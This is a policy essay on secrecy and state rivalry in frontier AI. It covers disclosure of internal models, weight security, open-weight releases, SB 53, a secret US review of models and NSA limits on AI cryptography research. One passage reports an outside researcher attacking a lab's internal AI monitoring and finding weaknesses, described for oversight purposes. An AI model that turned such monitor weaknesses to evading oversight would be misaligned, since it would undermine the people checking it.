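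None of these explanations requires a foreign rival. But internal models make the rivalry between states harder to judge, since governments and the public can't see how far ahead the leading companies are. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't make it safe. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills this, and she writes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

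What should companies disclose about such models? Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose four kinds of information:

- what the models can do, and how they differ from public ones;
- which tasks they perform, and how long they work without human direction;
- what safeguards the company uses, and how it has tested them;
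- who may use the models, and what uses the company prohibits.

Some of these disclosures could make a race worse. If a company announced that it was moving much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel forced to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or auditors in confidence. This would help officials, but the public would again have to rely on someone else's judgement.

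### Guarding weights and hiding findings

The national security case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, because a thief who copies them can remove the model's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes five levels of security, based on the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
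| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Most operations by leading intelligence services |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The higher levels require companies to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, screen those people and isolate the computers that store the weights. The RAND team thought that no company could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

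Spending on levels 4 and 5 is good evidence that rivalry between states affects a company, because ordinary competitors rarely have the skills of an intelligence service and would risk prosecution. By that measure the effect has been modest, since companies generally reach only level 2 or 3. One sign of change is that Anthropic told Mills it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

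A company can protect its model's weights and still disclose what it knows about the dangers. Outside testers can examine a model on the company's own computers without being able to copy it. Charnock and colleagues describe a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A company may have to keep such weaknesses secret until it has fixed them, but it can tell the public that they existed. Withholding test results as too sensitive to publish would keep warnings from people who could act on them and do little to protect the weights.

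### Bostrom's case for partial openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short and medium term, because more people could use and improve the technology. But he worried about the final stage of a race to build superintelligence. If everyone has the leader's methods, competitors stay close together, and a leader that pauses for safety soon falls behind. Secrecy could preserve a lead long enough for the leader to take safety precautions.

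Bostrom also saw dangers in secrecy, because openness makes it less likely that one group will monopolise the technology and lets outsiders check a project's intentions. He favoured partial openness, in which a project shares its safety work and goals but may keep other methods secret. On this view, Anthropic had good reason to redact details that could speed up other developers, but much less reason to give the public a vaguer estimate than it gave METR.

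Later work has complicated this argument. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because they can repair it. Some AI harms, such as persuasive disinformation, cannot be repaired as quickly, so Shevlane and Dafoe warn against simply copying the norms of computer security. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that critics of open models should count only the risk these models add beyond that of existing technology, such as search engines. They found too little evidence to measure this added risk for most kinds of misuse.

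Both papers deal with misuse and do little to weaken Bostrom's point about racing. A more serious problem for his argument is that secrecy may no longer provide much of a lead, because employees change companies and competitors can distil released models. Chinese developers have kept up even though American companies have withheld their methods for years, though perhaps they would be closer still if those companies published everything.

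### Why Chinese companies give their weights away

Rivalry between states does not always lead companies to hide their best work. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, along with a paper on how it had trained the model.

A country that is behind has less to lose from openness. Foreign developers improve its models for free and build products that depend on them. Free models also lower the prices American companies can charge. Users who run them on their own computers don't need access to China's scarce chips and don't have to send their data to China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that closed models give only temporary protection against a disruptive technology, and that openness helps attract talented staff.

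Chinese companies release open models mostly for commercial reasons, but their government also encourages it. China's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 calls for more support for open-source AI and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to it. The US government's AI Action Plan also called for leading American open models "founded on American values", so that other countries would not build on Chinese ones. Belief in a race can therefore be a reason to release models as well as to keep them secret.

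Companies that release model weights can still withhold a lot. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights but disclose much less about risks than Anthropic and OpenAI do. A company can also release one model's weights and withhold those of a stronger one, as Alibaba did in September 2025 when it sold access to its largest model, Qwen3-Max.

If Chinese companies favor openness because they are behind, they should become more secretive as they catch up. Beijing had evidently not forbidden open release by October 2026, when the strongest open-weight model still came from Z.ai. But that model trailed the best closed ones, so the prediction can't be properly tested until a Chinese company has a model that American laboratories would want to copy.

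### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, limits company secrecy. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took a very large amount of computing power to train. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report such dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

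SB 53 also covers unreleased models. Developers must send the same office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither text specifies what companies must disclose about internal models.

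The public learns less from SB 53 than these duties suggest. The summaries go to officials and are exempt from California's public records law. Companies may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, as well as information that could harm public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Anthropic could probably have justified many of the METR redactions under such a rule.

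A legislature could also demand to see the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting METR's report at all, but thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Members could read it without passing it to OpenAI or DeepSeek. If Anthropic is only concerned about other developers seeing the full report, it should have little objection.

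## Secret government review of new AI models in the United States

Since August 2026 the US government has reviewed new AI models under rules it refuses to publish. By that autumn it had also asked leading laboratories to pause some research on code-breaking. The government is secretive partly because it fears foreign spies, but the secrecy also hides how closely it supervises an industry it promised to leave alone.

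### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The Trump administration came late to testing AI models. A legal commentary on Mondaq attributes its change of mind to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. In May, the White House dropped an earlier version of its AI executive order after technology executives had already gathered there for the signing ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. Trump signed the final version on 2 June. In the text, the White House promises to protect American technology from theft by adversaries and to enhance "global AI dominance", so rivalry between states was part of the official reasoning.

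The order gave several departments 60 days to develop the classified test of hacking ability. Before designating a covered frontier model, the NSA's director must consult the White House cyber and science advisers and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Officials have to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

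The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets the model. The model then goes to "trusted partners" that the developer and the government select together.

Suppose a developer has a covered model ready on 1 March and agrees to the full review. Officials can examine it until 31 March. A bank or an electricity company might then get it as a trusted partner, and use it to find and fix weaknesses in its systems before attackers have the same tool. The public gets the model last, and the order sets no limit on the trusted partners' head start, so the total delay can be much longer than 30 days.

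The order's clause against mandatory licensing doesn't prevent officials from using other legal powers or pressuring a company that wants government contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and treats this as separate from the order's voluntary approach.

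The order also created a clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, to deal with the software flaws that AI finds. The Treasury leads it, together with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, the president's main adviser on cybersecurity. Its job is to keep companies and agencies from duplicating each other's searches, confirm the flaws they report, and decide which repairs go out first. Taking part is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the next budget.

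The same briefing points to weaknesses in the review. Developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Government computers that hold sensitive details of many companies' models would also be an attractive target for hackers.

### A framework that companies could read

Early in August an official told reporters that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House then showed it to the industry (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 3 August 2026). Officials met top technology companies at the White House on 4 August.

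The public learned only fragments of the framework. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported one after the meeting, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that the text was still unpublished in September.

The exemption for open models is odd if the only aim is to keep dangerous hacking tools away from attackers, because nobody can recall a model's weights after release. Officials may have judged open models too weak to matter, although on Epoch AI's figures, Z.ai's open model was as good at hacking by October as the best closed models had been shortly before Trump signed the order. An American review could not have stopped a Chinese company from releasing that model, and reviewing only American open models would have put them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. Rivalry could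 therefore explain the exemption, though no official has given that reason on record.

### The records the government withheld

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of presidential power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the organisation's account of the case. In its complaint, Protect Democracy asks the court to order the rules released quickly (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). Its lawyers called the review a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

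In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the terms companies accept when they join GOLD EAGLE, the documents that identify the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The two sides had reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to hand over the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

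In a letter of 30 October, the government refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. An index sent with the letter describes each withheld record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises both documents.

| Record | Date | Pages | Main grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential advice |
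| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | Confidential advice |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories about trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The national-security exemption applies only to properly classified information. By invoking it, the government claims that at least part of the framework is classified, although it had invited companies to review the framework in August. According to the letter, disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

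The claim of confidential advice looks weaker for a finished framework than for a draft order, because the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that agencies cannot use this exemption to hide the rules they apply. But Protect Democracy would also have to defeat the national-security claim, and judges usually defer to the government on classification. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these grounds.

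The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The government pointed only to the draft order of 24 May for the legal authority behind GOLD EAGLE and the framework. A president needs little authority to invite companies to cooperate, so Allen's claim that the review has no legal basis at all goes too far if the programme is truly voluntary. If officials can stop a release, however, they need a law authorising them to do so, and none of the withheld records appears to be a legal opinion that identifies one.

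### How the White House came to choose customers

Under the order, developers and officials choose the trusted partners together, but the index suggests that a laboratory proposes some of its customers and the White House decides which of them may have the model early. The index describes the 28 messages as identifying partners "cleared" for access to a covered model before release. The names, according to the index, come from confidential customer lists that the National Cyber Director's office had received for national security purposes.

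Officials sent the first message five weeks before the date on the framework, so they were approving customers before they had finished the rules. Over the next 12 weeks they sent a message every three days on average.

A security firm that gets a stronger model weeks before its competitors can find flaws they would miss, and a software company with early access can repair its products before hackers test them. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help with access to covered models. Because the names are classified, outsiders can't tell whether any of them have received a model early, or whether early access went to the laboratories' largest customers.

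Allen argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products and who may use them, without oversight by Congress or outside experts. He adds that the same administration has retaliated against an AI company that limited how its technology could be used. Protect Democracy is a party to the lawsuit and has an interest in making the review look arbitrary. But without published criteria, officials cannot easily show that they treat companies alike.

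*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios in December, reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei approved of the policy, but he compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime, a phrase that the government's opponents in court had also used. He names neither the models nor his sources. The suspension at Anthropic makes his report more believable, but it is only one case.

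The intelligence agencies' role in AI policy grew during the autumn. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force"*, October 2026). Clayton oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies, and VandeHei thinks this almost certainly helped him get the job. In a statement quoted in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Clayton reminded the companies that they had promised in a "historic White House Accord" to act responsibly.

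### AI finds weaknesses in encryption

The NSA's interest in unreleased models soon extended from hacking to mathematics. Online banking and private messages depend on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product would take impossibly long unless someone finds a mathematical shortcut. A large quantum computer could use such a shortcut. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematical problems.

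In July 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had helped find new attacks on two cryptographic methods. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both attacks in detail, since neither endangered any system in use.

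The companies handled more dangerous findings differently. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. They had been discussing this privately with the administration since the summer, and it asked them to pause the work.

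The secret began to come out on 30 November, when Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers replied that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical.

Two days later the NSA called on organisations to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption. According to Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, the NSA advised owners and suppliers of national security systems to list the vulnerable methods they use and make them easy to replace. It advised them not to wait, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can decrypt it. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum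 cryptography*.

The warning alarmed people partly because it was so vague. Caputo and colleagues write that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the attack announced on 30 November. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but both plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

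They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They kept their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries secret, and restricted access to the findings.

### The NSA and code-breaking research

The NSA was also considering permanent limits on such research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two anonymous sources on the proposals. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography. The NSA would see important findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. The sources also said all three companies had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November, but VandeHei was unsure that all had complied.

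The agency publicly denied that it was slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The *New York Times* had also reported the request, so the agency very probably made it.

Much of this secrecy would make sense even without a rival state, because criminals could use the same weaknesses and researchers who find a serious software flaw normally give its owners time to fix it before publishing. Rivalry better explains the more unusual measures. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. A clearance requirement also screens researchers largely by nationality, which does little to stop American criminals. Some foreign cryptographers at American companies might even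 lose access to their own discoveries, as scientists could under the born-secret rule for nuclear data.

Opponents of the pause also appeal to rivalry. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of the anonymous sources complained that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Those estimates refer to AI models in general, so they are weak evidence of how close Chinese researchers are to the same discoveries. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry leaders and independent experts argue more broadly that research controls would harm national security.

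Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called encryption a special case and said officials were right to decide "who sees what when". The joint statement OpenAI had issued a day earlier was less supportive. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The NSA also has its own interest in seeing new weaknesses first, because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. Its public call to upgrade encryption shows that it gave considerable weight to defence, since keeping quiet would have left foreign messages easier to read. But it could still use the weaknesses against anyone who upgrades slowly, and a requirement to report findings to the NSA first would let it decide how long others wait for a warning.

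### Whether security requires secret rules

The case for secrecy is that publishing a test of hacking ability would reveal which attacks work. Publication could also help developers train a model to pass without making it safer, or show spies which models are most worth stealing. These are good reasons to classify the test, but they apply much less to other things the government is hiding.

| What the government keeps secret | What an adversary could do with it | What secrecy costs others |
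|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and detailed results | Learn methods of attack and pick a model to steal | Scientists cannot check whether the test measures real danger |
| The threshold for a covered model | Little, though a developer could aim to stay just below it | Developers cannot plan, and outsiders cannot see whether officials apply it evenly |
| Names of trusted partners | Hack a partner to reach an unreleased model | Competitors cannot see who has a head start |
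| How companies apply, and how officials choose partners | Little | Smaller companies cannot prepare, and those turned down may not know why |
| Legal authority | Almost nothing | Congress and the public cannot check the limits on officials' power |

The government has already published a good deal about the procedure in the order, including the 30 days and the list of agencies. Seven pages might mention abilities that officials fear, but they could hardly contain a full set of hacking tests. The claim that no part of them is safe to release is therefore hard to believe. A judge could read the document in private and decide.

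The encryption case supports secrecy about methods of attack. Anthropic published its July attacks in detail because they threatened no system in use, and withheld the later ones because they affected cryptography that people rely on. The case also shows that the government can tell the public about a danger and how to respond without explaining how to exploit it. The NSA could do the same for its review of models by publishing the procedure and keeping the tests classified.

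Politics may explain some of the secrecy that security concerns do not. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a post in which the White House denied conducting oversight of AI models and said such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". An administration that describes oversight this way has reason to hide its own review. VandeHei found it unclear why officials hide the stricter regulation, and embarrassment is at least as plausible a reason as fear of China.

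Some secrecy about testing predates the review. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing the results.

### Whether secret rules favour large companies

A company that has read the framework can design a model's release around it, hire people with the right clearances and find customers whom officials are likely to approve. A new company has to guess what the framework requires and cannot object to rules it hasn't seen, while the companies that officials invited in August could at least comment. Customers whom the White House clears also gain an advantage over their competitors.

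But the review has also hurt the largest developers considerably. Anthropic had to suspend access to a model, and all three leading laboratories reportedly interrupted research on cryptography. The exemption for open models spares many smaller companies from the review. If the large laboratories had designed the rules to keep competitors out, they would probably not have exempted the cheap open models that undercut their prices.

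The evidence therefore shows that large companies have an information advantage, but not that they asked for secret rules. Keeping the trusted partners' names secret does suit them, because publishing the names would reveal parts of their customer lists. The claim of regulatory capture would be stronger if emails or minutes showed that companies had pressed officials to keep the framework from competitors, or had helped to write the exemptions. The index lists no such records, but Protect Democracy did not request that kind of correspondence.

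The lack of public checking is a more serious problem than favouritism, and it affects the large companies as well. If officials approve a model that later helps someone shut down a hospital, outsiders will not know whether the test missed the danger or officials overlooked the result. If officials hold back a harmless model, its developer may not be free to say so. Classification also makes it harder to notice when a reviewer has mixed motives. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, three days after the order, told the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA therefore has reason to want the same models whose dangers it judges.

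Congress could reduce this problem without publishing anything sensitive, for example by giving selected members and independent scientists access to the test and its results. These reviewers could report whether the threshold is sensible and whether officials apply it consistently. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewers, but they would not be relying only on the agencies and companies involved.

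### What remains unknown

Basic facts about the framework were still missing in October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked that month which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally that cannot test an American model before release would have to rely on Washington's word about the risks. It is also unclear what the companies promised in the White House Accord.

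Judging what rivalry has caused depends mostly on why officials reportedly rejected the models. If they held models back because China might steal them, competition between states has led to strict regulation, contrary to the usual prediction that it makes governments lenient. If the models failed a safety test that any government might apply, rivalry played a smaller part in the decision. Officials may also have rejected models because of a political quarrel with a developer, which the published evidence cannot rule out.

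Neither the NSA nor the companies have named the weak encryption methods. The advice to adopt post-quantum standards suggests that they are among the older methods that quantum computers also threaten. Nobody has said publicly whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the laboratories reported them. Reuters could not establish whether the proposed limits on research would be binding, which agency would enforce them, or how many companies they would cover.

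## How states watch their own AI researchers and laboratories

The NSA's proposal to require clearances for sensitive cryptography research treats the researchers themselves as a security risk. A government that believes it is in a race has reason to see them that way, especially if it accepts what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the "dominance doctrine", the view that even a small lead could become insurmountable.

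A lead in AI consists largely of model weights and ideas, which are easier to move than shipyards or missile factories. An engineer with enough access could copy the weights onto a drive. A company can prevent this by limiting who may copy them, but its researchers will still know its training methods. States therefore also care where researchers travel, whom they meet and who employs them next.

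### Vetting and clearances

The US government investigates the finances, relatives and foreign contacts of people who need access to classified information. Most AI company employees do work that belongs to the company, so they need no clearance and the company does its own vetting. In June 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their checks on staff and recruits because of worries about Chinese spying.

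The US government is now taking a larger part in securing AI laboratories. According to commentary on Mondaq, Executive Order 14409 offers developers protection against insider risks if they join its voluntary review. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes a bill by Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly that would direct the NSA to advise on guarding advanced AI against foreign theft, sabotage and espionage. While such advice could apply to all staff equally, officials have also considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models altogether. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the June order left out this idea because the industry objected.

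Vetting produces many false alarms when spies are rare. Suppose that 5 of 10,000 employees are spies and a screening method flags 80 per cent of spies and 2 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 4 spies and about 200 innocent people, so 98 per cent of those flagged will have done nothing wrong. That error rate may be acceptable if a flag leads to a discreet check of computer logs, but not if it leads to dismissal.

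### When sharing knowledge counts as an export

American export law can treat a conversation between colleagues as an export. If an engineer in California explains controlled chip technology to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, this counts as a "deemed export" to China, and the company may need a licence. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or published research.

In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. The company had no way to screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and also blocked its own foreign employees. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, but could impose similar controls on future models from any laboratory.

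This episode is better evidence than most that rivalry leads governments to restrict AI researchers, because the controls applied to particular frontier models. The controls were also very crude, since a foreign engineer with years of service lost access while an American hired the week before would not have been covered.

### Monitoring at work and the Ding case

Companies can monitor what employees do with files, whatever country the employees come from. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint checks for some rooms and kept sensitive systems off the internet. Staff on one secret project had to check that a colleague was on it before discussing it in a shared office. This resembles the compartmentalisation of the Manhattan Project, and may cause similar problems if people who could spot a mistake never hear about the work.

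The best-known AI theft case shows what such monitoring can catch and miss. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal account from May 2022 to April 2023. During the same period he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own.

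The indictment describes how Ding avoided detection for months. He pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. A colleague swiped Ding's badge at an American office while he was in China. When Google noticed another upload in December 2023, Ding told its investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work. Google discovered the earlier copying after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI company.

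The documents dealt with how Google designs, builds and connects its AI chips. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let a rival "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. But The Wire China noted that the prosecution offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the documents to anyone.

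In January 2026 the jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a talent programme run by the Shanghai government, in which he said he wanted to help China obtain internationally competitive computing power. Judge Vince Chhabria found this and the other evidence insufficient and threw out all seven espionage convictions on 20 August, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the theft convictions stand.

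Judge Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing.

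In October the State Department nevertheless sanctioned Ding's company, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related entities. The law it used covers significant theft of American trade secrets and doesn't require proof that the thief meant to help a foreign government. The case shows that AI secrets are vulnerable to insiders, but it doesn't show that China's government recruited Ding. Rivalry may still have affected the decision to prosecute. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Chhabria said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a country other than China.

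Other cases have even less connection with a foreign state. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking secrets before joining OpenAI, an American competitor. On 9 October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026) that OpenAI saw no sign of access to model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and nobody has publicly shown a foreign link.

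### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage and other threats. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023) reports that in practice the initiative mostly pursued university scientists of Chinese origin over "research integrity". Most prominently, it accused scientists of failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants. The government openly investigated about 150 academics and brought criminal charges against two dozen.

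Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. The government dropped all charges a year later.

H. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, saw very little evidence that the China Initiative had uncovered actual transfers of trade secrets to China. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) called it a waste of resources and attention. Undisclosed foreign funding can matter even without theft because it may divide a researcher's loyalties, but a mistake on a grant form is weak evidence of spying.

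Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022. In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats*, he said that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutions and that China's government remained an exceptional threat. But he said that grouping the cases under one country's name had created the impression that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Olsen promised that his division would supervise academic cases and examine the evidence of intent and the connection to national security before deciding whether to prosecute.

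The pattern had begun long before 2018. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study of the Economic Espionage Act, found that the share of defendants with Chinese names rose from 17 per cent in 1997–2009 to 52 per cent afterwards. According to the South China Morning Post's *US espionage prosecutions ‘discriminatory’ against Chinese and Asian defendants*, a later study found that more than 20 per cent of defendants of Chinese descent were never convicted of any crime, against 11 per cent of those of Western descent. More theft for Chinese companies could explain the increase in prosecutions, but not the higher rate of failed cases. Since the increase began around 2009, the race for frontier AI can't have been its original cause.

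Republicans in the House of Representatives have tried to revive the China Initiative through instructions accompanying a 2026 spending bill, which directed the Justice Department to reopen an office to counter Chinese espionage in business and academia. NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* reported that lawmakers removed the language after civil rights groups objected.

Investigations may have increased anyway. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) quotes the defence lawyer Robert Fisher, who reported a "large uptick" in cases involving researchers with links to China. Some of his clients had had their homes searched or been questioned at the border, though most investigations had not led to charges. One lawyer's caseload doesn't show how common such investigations are nationally, but official statistics on prosecutions would miss those that ended without charges.

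### What scientists of Chinese descent reported

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, as the initiative was ending.

| Response | Per cent |
|---|---|
| Found it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier | 86 |
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72 |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65 |
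| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61 |
| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who had received them) | 45 |
| Feared conducting research | 42 |
| Felt unwelcome in the United States | 35 |

Of the 445 respondents who intended to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Engineering and computer science faculty were especially likely to want to avoid the grants. Yet 89 per cent of respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

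These percentages are probably too high for the whole population. Xie and colleagues ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an organisation founded in response to Chen's arrest, and could not draw a random sample. They warn that the results may exaggerate the initiative's harm because of who chose to answer and how they answered. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67 per cent cited government investigations, but almost as many, 65 per cent, cited anti-Asian hate and violence.

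The team also traced scientists' moves through the affiliations on their published papers. According to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, 900 scientists of Chinese descent left in 2010 and 2,621 left in 2021, and departures rose 75 per cent after the initiative began. By 2021, 67 per cent of those who left went to China, up from 48 per cent in 2010.

The initiative can't account for all of this. By 2018 the number of junior scientists returning to China was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level, partly because Chinese universities offered better pay and more research money. The pandemic then also affected travel and public hostility during the same years. The figures are consistent with the initiative pushing some people out, but don't show how many would have stayed without it.

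Investigations can also reduce the output of scientists who stay. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that after an earlier crackdown by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, scientists with previous Chinese collaborators published less in the life sciences and their papers had less impact. The paper also reports interviews with 12 scientists, most of whom had worked or planned to work with colleagues in China. They were reluctant to start or continue such projects, and two had lost their funding for several years.

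### Travel limits in China

China relies more on keeping its researchers at home. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans in advance and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met.

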